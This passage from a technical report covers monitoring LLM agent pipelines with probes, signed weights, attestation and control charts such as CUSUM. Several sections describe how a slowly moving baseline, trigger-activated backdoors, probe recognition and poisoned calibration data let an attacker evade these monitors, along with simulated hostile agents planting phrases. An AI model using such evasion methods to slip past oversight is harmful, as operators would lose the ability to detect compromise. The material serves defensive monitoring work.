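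On a larger version of TinyChange, B3IT scored an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. For the same money, a temperature-0 version of the test from Gao and colleagues scored 0.61, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for just one step. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the operator will probably have to find new ones after every real change.

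| Method | Needs from the provider | Requests per check | A small change it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning, over half the time |
| Dima and colleagues | Text | Thousands | 3% of texts coming from another model |
| Miao and colleagues | Text | 250 | Swap within a model family |
| Leshin and colleagues | Text | 800 | Temperature lowered by 0.1, after 18 checks |
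| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15 | One step of fine-tuning |

### Changes found at commercial providers

Log-probability tracking is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues could run it hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They compared adjacent windows of 24 readings and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

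| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers asked four of the providers about some of the earlier changes, but none confirmed a cause. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what they are getting. No changes were detected at OpenAI, which suggests there were no large ones, but the strict threshold would have missed small ones.

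B3IT found 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. At least one was publicly documented. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who had not read the changelog would have been using a model twice the size under the old name. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure and to return log-probabilities where they can.

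Services can also differ from the published model without changing over time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Log-probability tracking across all providers found about one change per endpoint every 14 months, so an operator who rents a single model should expect an occasional alarm without an attacker. In December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the same researchers' November data for the model Kimi K2, almost every check of the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot,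 the model's creator, triggered none.

A change in settings can trigger these tests even when the model is the same. Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek's model in place but instructed it to answer in lowercase, and their test detected a difference in at least 99 of 100 audits.

### What probes miss

Probes sent directly to a provider test only the model and the provider's software. They would not have detected the developer's change to postmark-mcp, which is a tool. They also miss a weakened filter, a poisoned memory entry and an edit to the operator's system prompt, because the probe request includes none of these. To cover the system prompt, the operator can attach the production version to some probes, although the longer requests cost more.

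A compromise may also affect only some requests. If an intruder diverts 10% of requests to another model, only about 25 of an audit's 250 probes will reach it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this kind of random substitution greatly weakens statistical tests. Miao and colleagues estimate the diverted share from the mixture of answers, which could help an investigation. In simulations with requests split evenly between two models, their estimate from 250 requests was typically off by six percentage points.

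An intruder who controls the service could also recognise the probes and send them to the original model. A request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to spot. Varied probes sent from the same account as production traffic would be harder to recognise. Providers can also block one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

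### A model that misbehaves only on a trigger

An attacker can alter a model so that it behaves normally until it reads a particular phrase, such as an invented company name, and then approves any payment to that company. Probes are very unlikely to contain the phrase. Chauvin and colleagues define two services as equivalent only if their answers have the same distribution for *all* prompts, and no finite set of probes can establish that.

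Guessing the trigger is impractical. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 16 billion possible triggers of just two tokens. Testing them all at 1,000 an hour would take about 1,900 years.

A sensitive probe might still detect when the altered model replaces the original. Fine-tuning usually changes weights that affect every prompt, so training a trigger into a model may also shift its log-probabilities for "x". TinyChange includes no models with triggers, so its results do not show how often this would happen. If the altered model was already in place when the operator recorded the baseline, the probe would find no shift. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and add code that sends only requests containing the trigger to a different model, so the original would still answer every probe.

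An operator with a trusted copy of the weights could check real answers instead. *DiFR* (2025) describes comparing a service's output with what a trusted copy produces from the same random seed. Almost all the tokens should match. This could expose a triggered answer, but only if the operator checked that session. An operator who rechecks 1% of sessions would have a 1% chance of catching a trigger used once.

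### Signed weights and hardware attestation

Cryptographic checks examine the model's files, so they do not depend on finding the right prompt. The publisher computes and signs a *hash* of the weights, which is a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. An operator who hosts the model can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. Any edit made after signing would cause a mismatch, even one that adds a trigger no probe would set off.

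This check is not possible with a rented model, and a valid signature on a file does not prove that the server loaded it. *Hardware attestation* can address both problems. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement of which software and weights were loaded there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this the most robust defence against software-level substitution and concludes that no software-based method lets users reliably catch a determined adversary.

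Unlike probing, attestation needs the provider's cooperation. Someone also has to distribute trustworthy hashes of the weights and the serving software, and outsiders need that software's source code to check what it does. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the service is running the approved model, so it won't reveal a trigger that an attacker planted before the publisher signed the weights.

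## Establishing normal behaviour and deciding whether it may move

Unlike a model's files, which the operator can check against a signed hash, a block rate has no exact reference, so the operator has to estimate its normal range from the pipeline's own history. Quality engineers call this stage *Phase I*. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) define it as retrospective screening and estimation, in which the engineer collects past data, removes anything abnormal and computes limits from the rest. Jiang and Yang point out that these limits are still uncertain estimates, although the people who use them often treat them as fixed.

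### How much history a baseline needs

Control limits become less reliable when they are based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points, according to *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026), a paper on hospital control charts. For a daily count, that means about four weeks of history, and even then the limits can be far off. Suppose the invented pipeline's daily block count follows a normal distribution and the operator sets limits three standard deviations from the mean. With the true standard deviation, a false alarm would occur about once every 370 days. An estimate from 28 days is typically off by about 14%, which would change the average time between false alarms to 105 days if the estimate is too low, or four years if it is too high. In the second case, the chart is also less sensitive than the operator thinks. With 100 days of history, the typical error falls to 7%, which narrows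 the range for the average time between false alarms to between six months and two years.

CUSUM is especially sensitive to an error in the baseline mean because it adds the same error at every step. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, take a CUSUM whose average run length would be 100 if the mean were known, and show that estimating the mean changes this figure substantially, even with 1,000 past observations. Under a standard approximation, an error of one standard error in the mean changes the average run length to 64 or 162 with 100 past observations, depending on the direction of the error, and to 86 or 116 with 1,000.

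They propose raising the threshold by a margin that allows for the error. A computer resamples the real history to create many artificial ones, estimates a baseline from each, and calculates how far a threshold set from that baseline would fall short of the one needed. The operator picks a margin that covers the shortfall in, say, 90% of the artificial histories. The chart then reaches its intended average run length about 90% of the time, with a modest increase in detection delay. The basic version resamples single observations, which assumes they are independent. Resampling whole weeks would be safer for daily data with a weekly pattern.

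For one type of CUSUM, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 calibration samples when the false-alarm guarantee has to hold. At one sample a day, that takes 100 days, and few agent pipelines stay the same for that long. Anthropic changed Claude Code three times in six weeks during the episode described earlier. Hourly counts give more samples, but counts from neighbouring hours resemble each other, and four weeks of data still include only four of each weekday.

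### Checking that the calibration period was clean

If someone had already compromised the pipeline during calibration, the baseline makes the compromise look normal. The operator can first plot the calibration data against the limits computed from it and investigate every point outside them. If they find a cause, such as an outage or an attack, they can drop that point and recompute the limits. Dropping points just because they are extreme makes the limits too narrow. With normally distributed data, deleting the most extreme 5% of days shrinks the standard deviation by about 13% and more than triples the false-alarm rate.

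Less drastic methods limit the influence of unusual data on the baseline. In *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) give past aberrations less weight when they estimate normal levels of sick leave. Anhøj and colleagues use software that estimates variation from the changes between successive points and ignores any change more than about 3.27 times the average change.

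None of this helps if the compromise lasted for the whole calibration period, because no day stands out. Anyone who installed the newest postmark-mcp package on 18 September 2025 would have recorded the extra recipient as normal from the first email. To rule out such cases, the operator needs evidence beyond the statistics. They can verify the hashes of the model and tools, reconcile the period's emails and payments with outside records, and have people read a sample of sessions. They can also send known attacks to a copy of the pipeline and check that the filter blocks as many as it did when they installed it.

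Attackers can also poison the data used to learn a baseline. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that learned a backbone network's normal traffic using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in data. Poisoned training traffic raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 24%. The group's follow-up, *Antidote* (2009), developed a defence for the same detector.

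*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) trained 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed after contaminating 1% to 10% of it. Contamination affected some detectors far more than others, and their performance on clean data did not predict which. PCA was among the more stable ones. Rubinstein and colleagues had fooled a PCA detector, but probably because they designed their poisoned traffic for it. An operator can run a similar test by adding simulated attacks to a copy of the calibration data, re-estimating the baseline and measuring how much detection worsens. A good result would still be weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the monitor.

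### Weekdays, growth and known releases

A fixed model's performance on a fixed task can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Its average score did not drift, but daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variance and moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. The paper suggests that providers may save computation when their servers are busy, but it does not establish the cause. Calibration should therefore cover whole weeks and all hours of the day, although the study tested only one model on one problem, and other pipelines may have weaker rhythms or none. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models daily, found small fluctuations without a consistent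 trend over two weeks in August 2026, but they were large enough for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to swap places.

User traffic can also follow a regular cycle. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one platform and found that traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings, in UTC. But *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests to a global marketplace, probably because its users live in many time zones. An operator should therefore check for a cycle before correcting for one.

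Longer-term changes can be larger than either rhythm. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred within a year, while the popular models and the user base changed. A chart of answer length with limits set from the first month's data would have raised alarms almost constantly, though nothing in the study points to a compromise.

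If only the volume of sessions changes, the operator can chart the block rate instead of the daily count. The limits must be wider on quiet days, because a rate computed from fewer sessions varies more. Anhøj and colleagues give an example from a Danish children's diabetes clinic. In April 2020, the patients' average blood-sugar measure rose above the upper limit of an ordinary chart. Far fewer patients than usual had attended during the first month of lockdown, and once the limits allowed for this, the April average fell within them.

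The operator can also fit a trend to the history and chart departures from it. But if the history includes a slow compromise, the trend will predict further drift, and the chart may not show that drift as a departure.

The operator needs a log of every change to the model, prompt, tools and filter, so that no calibration window mixes data from before and after a change. Xie recommends suspending old calibration guarantees after such a break and rebuilding them. A staged release speeds up the rebuilding. If the new version of the invented pipeline handles 10% of sessions for a week, it will process 14,000 sessions and block about 140, which gives a standard error of about 8% of the block rate if blocks are independent. The old version runs on the same days, so weekday effects largely cancel when the operator compares the two. An attacker could time a change to coincide with a release, so it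 helps to write down the expected effects beforehand and investigate any others.

### When counts vary more than counting theory allows

Once the calibration data are clean, the operator can set limits. If sessions are independent, the invented pipeline's daily block count, which averages 200, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 14, the figure used so far. Three-sigma limits, which lie three standard deviations from the mean, are then 158 and 242, and about one normal day a year falls outside them.

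But suppose the operator computes the standard deviation from the past counts and gets 28. These counts are *overdispersed*, meaning they vary more than independent events would. The limits of 158 and 242 are only 1.5 true standard deviations from the mean, so about 13% of normal days fall outside them, causing nearly one false alarm a week.

Overdispersion is common in LLM traffic. *FineServe* models the number of requests per interval with a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean, because requests cluster too much for simpler models. Blocks may cluster too. If every blocked user retries three times and the filter blocks each retry, 200 blocks come from 50 users. The standard deviation of the block count is $4 \times \sqrt{50}$, also about 28.

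The problem can get worse as a service grows. Suppose instead that the block rate varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. At 20,000 sessions a day, the daily count again has a standard deviation of about 28. At 200,000 sessions, counting theory gives 44 but the true figure is about 244, so more than half of normal days would fall outside the theoretical limits. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* repeats a warning about this problem from the statistician David Laney, who devised a correction.

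### Empirical limits

Laney's method measures the excess variation and widens the limits to match. Let $p_i$ be the block rate on day $i$, $\bar p$ the average rate and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation that counting theory gives for that day. The operator computes $z_i = (p_i - \bar p)/\sigma_i$ for each day, averages the absolute changes from one day's $z$ to the next, and divides by 1.128. The result, $\sigma_z$, is about 1 if counting theory holds. The limits are

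$$\bar p \pm 3\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_z.$$

On the invented pipeline $\sigma_z$ is about 2, so the limits for the count move out to 116 and 284.

The wider limits bring false alarms back to about one a year, but they make the chart slower to detect a real change. If someone loosens the filter and the daily count falls to an average of 120, which is inside the limits, the chart has slightly less than an even chance of raising an alarm on any given day. The narrower limits would almost certainly have raised one on the first day.

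How much of that sensitivity the operator can recover depends on where the extra variation comes from. If it comes from retries, the operator can recover little, because 200 blocks from 50 users contain only about as much information as 50 independent blocks. If it follows the calendar or the mix of tasks, the operator can predict and subtract part of it.

### Autocorrelation and charts of prediction errors

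Each day may also resemble the days before it. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. Nixon and colleagues found it in the gaps between requests to many models, where both busy and quiet periods tended to persist.

Autocorrelation biases Laney's method, which estimates the standard deviation from day-to-day changes. If successive days have a correlation of 0.5, these changes are smaller than they would be between independent days, and the method underestimates the standard deviation by about 29%. False alarms then come about once a month. Averaging makes the problem worse because noise cancels less between correlated days. If the operator charts weekly averages and computes three-sigma limits as though days were independent, a normal week falls outside them about three times a year instead of once in seven years.

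Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, describes two usual remedies for correlation over time. The operator can keep charting the original values, with limits that allow for the correlation, or fit a time-series model and chart its prediction errors.

Disease surveillance offers a working example of the second approach. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a model in which the expected number of cases in week $i$, $\mu_i$, satisfies

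$$\log \mu_i = \theta + \beta t_i + \delta_{j(t_i)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\beta$ is a trend over time $t_i$, and $\delta$ is an adjustment for the season. The variance is $\phi\mu_i$, where a $\phi$ above 1 represents overdispersion. The system flags a week when the count exceeds its expected value by more than chance would plausibly explain. The model normally uses five years of data, which no operator of an LLM agent is likely to have, but a version with weekdays in place of seasons needs only weeks of data.

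Suppose the invented pipeline's filter blocks an average of 212 sessions on weekdays and 170 at weekends. The overall average is still 200. Subtracting the weekday pattern reduces the standard deviation from 28 to about 21. If the remaining variation has a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, using each day's error to help predict the next day's count reduces the standard deviation to about 18. Now someone loosens the filter on a Tuesday, and the count is 127 instead of the expected 212. The gap of 85 is nearly five standard deviations, so the chart raises an alarm at once.

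But the signal fades quickly. On Wednesday the model includes Tuesday's low count in its calculation and predicts about 170. The gap is then only 43, or 2.4 standard deviations, and it stays near there. Steiner mentions doubts about the efficiency of such charts because they lose information in this way. An operator could run a second chart that removes only the weekday pattern, with limits wide enough for the autocorrelation. It would be slower to react on the first day, but it would continue to show the full drop.

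### Separate charts for each type of task

Changes in the mix of tasks can also produce the same overdispersion. Suppose the invented pipeline spends 80% of its sessions on email, where the filter blocks 0.5%, and 20% on web research, where it blocks 3%. The overall rate is 1%. If the share of research varies from day to day with a standard deviation of just under five percentage points, the total count again has a standard deviation of about 28, even though neither block rate changes.

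Charting the two rates separately removes this variation. On a typical day the filter blocks about 80 email sessions and 120 research sessions, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11. A 40% fall in blocking is 3.6 standard deviations on the email chart and 4.4 on the research chart, compared with 2.9 on the chart of the total. This works only if the split matches the cause of the variation. Splitting by task would not help if, for example, the variation came from changes in the share of new users.

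### Simulated agents that keep learning

All these methods rely on normal behaviour staying the same, apart from patterns the operator can model. But agents with memory may change for legitimate reasons that nobody planned. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* tests how fixed and moving baselines perform when this happens.

The researchers simulated five agents, each running GPT-4o-mini with its own database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with a different part of the information and had to ask the others for the rest. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, but their behaviour never stabilised.

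The monitor sent the same questions to every agent at each step, converted the answers to embeddings and reduced the whole group's state to one number. With a fixed baseline from an early period, that number soon drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, though the agents were only learning. With a moving baseline estimated from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

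Next, the researchers made one agent turn hostile and give a planted phrase instead of real answers. The moving chart raised several alarms in a row when the change was abrupt, but when it was gradual, the limits moved along with the group's behaviour, which stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the abrupt attack and then partly recovered, whereas after the gradual attack it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

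Larger simulations gave more mixed results. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 hostile agents spread the phrase to the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than without an attack. With a smaller set of questions, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in groups of 1,000 or more. That increase is a real signal, but an operator looking at one system would struggle to notice it.

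### Why a moving baseline absorbs a change

The paper's first lemma explains the missed attacks. Let $S_t$ be the monitored statistic, and let $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ be the mean and standard deviation of the previous $w$ values. The chart raises an alarm when

$$\frac{|S_t - \hat\mu_t|}{\hat\sigma_t} > k.$$

Suppose every value from some moment on is higher by $\delta$. After $w$ more values, the whole window comes from after the change. Both $S_t$ and $\hat\mu_t$ are then higher by $\delta$, so $\delta$ cancels in $S_t - \hat\mu_t$, and $\hat\sigma_t$ is back to normal. The chance of an alarm is then exactly what it was before the change, so the chart can detect the change only during those $w$ steps.

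The table shows this for the invented pipeline with a 28-day moving baseline. The daily standard deviation is 28, and the loosened filter has cut the average count from 200 to 120.

| Days since the change | Moving average | Moving standard deviation | How far 120 is below the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 28 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 180 | 45 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 160 | 49 | 0.8 |
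| 21 | 140 | 45 | 0.4 |
| 28 | 120 | 28 | 0 |

The signal weakens faster than the moving average alone would cause, because a window that contains both old and new counts also has a larger standard deviation. After four weeks, 120 blocks a day counts as normal.

A gradual change is even harder to detect because each window contains only a small part of it. The paper proves that an attacker with enough hostile agents can move the statistic by any amount up to some ceiling and, by moving it slowly enough, keep the chance of an alarm as close to normal as they like.

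CUSUM accumulates small deviations, but it can still miss a slow change if the operator measures those deviations from a moving baseline. Once the baseline has absorbed the change, the deviations return to normal, and CUSUM keeps only what it accumulated in the meantime. It also subtracts a small allowance at each step so that ordinary noise does not build up, and a slow enough change stays below that allowance. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would accumulate every legitimate change as well as the attacker's.

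### How far the result reaches

The proofs assume that, without an attack, successive values of the statistic are independent and come from one distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption does not hold even in their own simulation, but they expect the results to extend to values whose dependence fades over time. The lemma also requires the change to shift the distribution's average without altering its shape, so a compromise that made the statistic more erratic could continue to affect the alarm rate.

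The agents were much simpler than commercial ones. They looked up answers in a database and had no tools or plans of their own. Running hundreds of simulations with a real model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a short program instead for the repeated runs and the larger groups. The two versions behaved similarly in a side-by-side comparison. The monitor also had an unrealistic advantage because it computed each step's number from the whole run, including later steps. A live monitor would need a reference period instead, and an attacker active during that period could distort it.

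The researchers conclude from these results that there is a general trade-off: a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, but letting the baseline move admits a slow attacker. They prove this for the two kinds of chart they study and conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate all legitimate change and catch every attacker. The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that tracks only one series of numbers, since a slow attack and slow learning can produce the same series. Operators usually have more information, including what they released and when.

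### Letting the baseline move safely

Operators can keep a *frozen reference*, a baseline from a period they have checked carefully, beside the moving one. The moving baseline reveals sudden changes, and the frozen reference shows how far the pipeline has moved in total. Suppose the daily block count falls by one a day. A 28-day moving average stays about 15 blocks above the current level, or half a standard deviation, so the moving chart raises no alarm. After 80 days, the count is 80 below the frozen reference. A chart of weekly averages against that reference would probably cross its limits within five to eight weeks, depending on the autocorrelation. Harmless drift would also trigger this alarm, so operators should review it before treating it as an incident.

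The second safeguard is to replace the frozen reference only after that review. The reviewer should be able to explain the movement, for example by a release or a new group of customers, and should repeat the original calibration checks. Jiang and Yang call this step requalification. They found less evidence for it from live operation than for the earlier statistical steps, so its reliability depends largely on the quality of the review.

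Between reviews, the operator can *cap* how far the baseline moves in total. With a 15% cap, the invented pipeline's moving average could range from 170 to 230 without approval. If recent data would push the average past either limit, it stops there and someone has to investigate. A slow change can still pass through the reviews themselves, because four approved falls of 15% would leave only 104 of the original 200 blocks. The operator should therefore keep the first reference permanently and compare each new reference with both the first and the previous one.

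Research on network intrusion suggests how much a slow attacker can do without a cap. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examined a detector that continually updates its average of normal web traffic, and proved that an attacker who controls a limited share of the traffic can move that average only a limited distance. Across 20 types of attack, moving it far enough for the attack to succeed took between 5% and 20% of all traffic, which would be 1,000 to 4,000 sessions a day on the invented pipeline. Few outsiders could send that many unnoticed. Someone who can edit the filter or the system prompt doesn't need to send any, because the edit affects every session. The operator has to rely on the cap against that attacker.

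## Control charts and CUSUM, worked through

An operator with a baseline still needs a rule for when a departure from it should trigger an alarm. Most industrial practice uses the Shewhart chart, the exponentially weighted average or CUSUM, which differ in how they use earlier observations.

One small compromise is enough to compare them. Someone weakens the invented pipeline's filter so that it blocks an average of 180 sessions a day instead of 200. If $x_t$ is the number of blocks on day $t$, the operator charts

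$$z_t = \frac{200 - x_t}{14},$$

which is how far the count falls short of the baseline, in standard deviations. It averages 0 before the change and about 1.4 afterwards. The 14 assumes independent sessions, and a later calculation uses 28 instead.

### The Shewhart chart

The oldest rule, which dates from the 1920s and 1930s, uses only the latest point. The operator raises an alarm if $z_t$ is above 3 or below −3. On a normal day the chance of that is 0.27%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days.

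After the filter weakens, a day's value has to fall another 1.6 standard deviations below the new average to cross the limit. The chance of this is about 5.7% a day, so the alarm takes about 18 days on average (1/0.057). Most days in that period are below 200, and together they are strong evidence of a change, but the chart never combines them. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that a chart this simple can cause unacceptable delays when the change is small.

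Engineers often add rules about runs of points, such as an alarm after seven in a row on the same side of the average. These rules help detect small changes, but a run of seven occurs by chance about once every 127 days.

### The exponentially weighted average

A second solution is to chart an average that gives recent days more weight:

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

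With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's value has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Averaging reduces noise, so the standard deviation of $E_t$ settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or one third. The limits can therefore be much closer to zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets them at ±2.938 of these standard deviations, or ±0.98.

The weakened filter pulls $E_t$ towards 1.4, and on average $E_t$ passes 0.98 on the sixth day. A higher $\lambda$ makes the rule more like a Shewhart chart, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is one. A lower $\lambda$ is better for detecting smaller changes. One drawback is that $E_t$ starts below zero, and so takes longer to pass 0.98, if the days before the compromise happened to have many blocks.

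### CUSUM

The third approach adds up the deviations. A plain running total of $z_t$ rises steadily after the filter weakens, but it also wanders when nothing is wrong. Its standard deviation is 10 after 100 normal days and keeps growing, so no fixed limit would work for long.

Page's CUSUM, published in 1954, fixes this in two steps. It subtracts a small allowance $k$ each day, so that the total tends to fall when nothing has changed, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

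$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The operator raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. This sum detects falls in the block count. To detect rises as well, the operator runs a second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$ and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds $h$.

Here are ten days of invented counts, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The filter weakens at the start of day 5.

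| Day | Blocks | $z_t$ | $z_t - k$ | CUSUM $S_t$ | Weighted average $E_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 186 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 204 | −0.29 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 214 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 179 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 190 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 165 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 186 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.71 | 0.78 |
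| 9 | 183 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 4.43 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 172 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.93 | 1.09 |

On day 3 the sum would have been −0.29, so it resets to zero. It passes 5 on day 10, six days into the compromise. The weighted average also crosses its limit that day. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because even the lowest count, 165, is only 2.5 standard deviations below 200.

CUSUM also estimates when the change began, which gives the operator a place to start investigating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, places the start just after the sum was last at zero. In this case, that correctly gives day 5. The average count since then, about 179, estimates the new level. Both estimates are less reliable for small changes, because the sum may return to zero after the change has begun.

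### How long each rule takes

The table gives the average number of days to an alarm. The figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except those in the 180-block row, which represents the weakened filter.

| Average daily blocks | Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | Weighted average | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 193 | 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
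| 186 | 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 180 | 1.4 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 172 | 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 158 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 130 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects the weakened filter about three times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. If the filter lets through 20 extra sessions per day, about 120 get through before CUSUM raises an alarm, compared with about 350 for the Shewhart chart. For large shifts, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. The weighted average performs almost the same as CUSUM, so an operator could reasonably choose whichever is easier to explain to colleagues.

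Many engineers run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together. The two charts' false alarms add up, and with these settings one could come as often as every 206 days. Widening the Shewhart limits to 3.5 standard deviations brings the combined interval back to at least 380 days, and the Shewhart chart would still almost certainly detect a fall to 120 blocks on the first day.

### Recomputing the delays with Siegmund's approximation

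The exact CUSUM figures require numerical integration, but a formula from the statistician David Siegmund comes close. Let $\delta$ be the true shift in standard deviations, so that $\Delta = \delta - k$ is the average daily step of the sum, and let $b = h + 1.166$. The added 1.166 allows for the fact that the sum usually jumps past its boundaries instead of landing exactly on them. For a CUSUM in one direction,

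$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2},$$

or simply $b^2$ when $\Delta = 0$.

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $b$ is 6.166. If nothing has changed, $\Delta$ is −0.5, and the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938 \text{ days}.$$

That figure is for one direction. Two sums raise false alarms twice as often, so the pair averages 469 days between false alarms, close to the exact 465. For a shift of half a standard deviation, $\Delta$ is 0 and the average time to an alarm is $6.166^2$, or 38 days. For the weakened filter, $\Delta$ is about 0.92 and the average is $(11.35 - 1)/1.69$, or 6.1 days. In both cases the sum for the opposite direction hardly ever raises an alarm, so the operator can ignore that sum in the calculation.

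The formula also shows that noisier data delays detection. If retries or changes in the task mix double the standard deviation to 28, the fall of 20 blocks is a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations. CUSUM then takes about 19 days to detect it, and the Shewhart chart about 89.

Those figures apply if the operator has measured the value of 28. If the operator wrongly uses 14, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every two weeks.

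### Choosing k and h

Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they most want to detect, measured in standard deviations. The default of 0.5 therefore targets a shift of one standard deviation, or 14 blocks a day, but it also works reasonably well for other shifts. For the weakened filter, the ideal $k$ is 0.71, which would shorten the delay from 6.1 days to about 5.8 with the same false-alarm rate. For a shift of half a standard deviation, $k = 0.25$ with $h$ at about 8.4 would detect it in 30 days instead of 38.

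If the shift is smaller than $k$, the sum still tends to fall after the change, so an alarm depends on a run of unusual days. With $k = 0.5$, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 140 days to detect.

The operator then sets $h$ to get the desired time between false alarms. Each extra unit of $h$ multiplies that time by roughly $e^{2k}$, which is about 2.7 when $k$ is 0.5, but adds only a fixed amount to the delay. Raising $h$ from 5 to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms from 469 to about 1,290 days, while the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift grows from 10.3 to 12.3 days.

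An operator who has just repaired a filter may want faster detection at first, in case the repair failed. A *head start* sets both sums to $h/2$ instead of zero when monitoring resumes. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 days if the shift is present at the restart. The average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 to 430 days.

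### CUSUM as a likelihood ratio

The choice $k = \delta/2$ comes from comparing two explanations of the data. Let $f_0$ be the probability density of $z_t$ before the change and $f_1$ the density afterwards. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a value is

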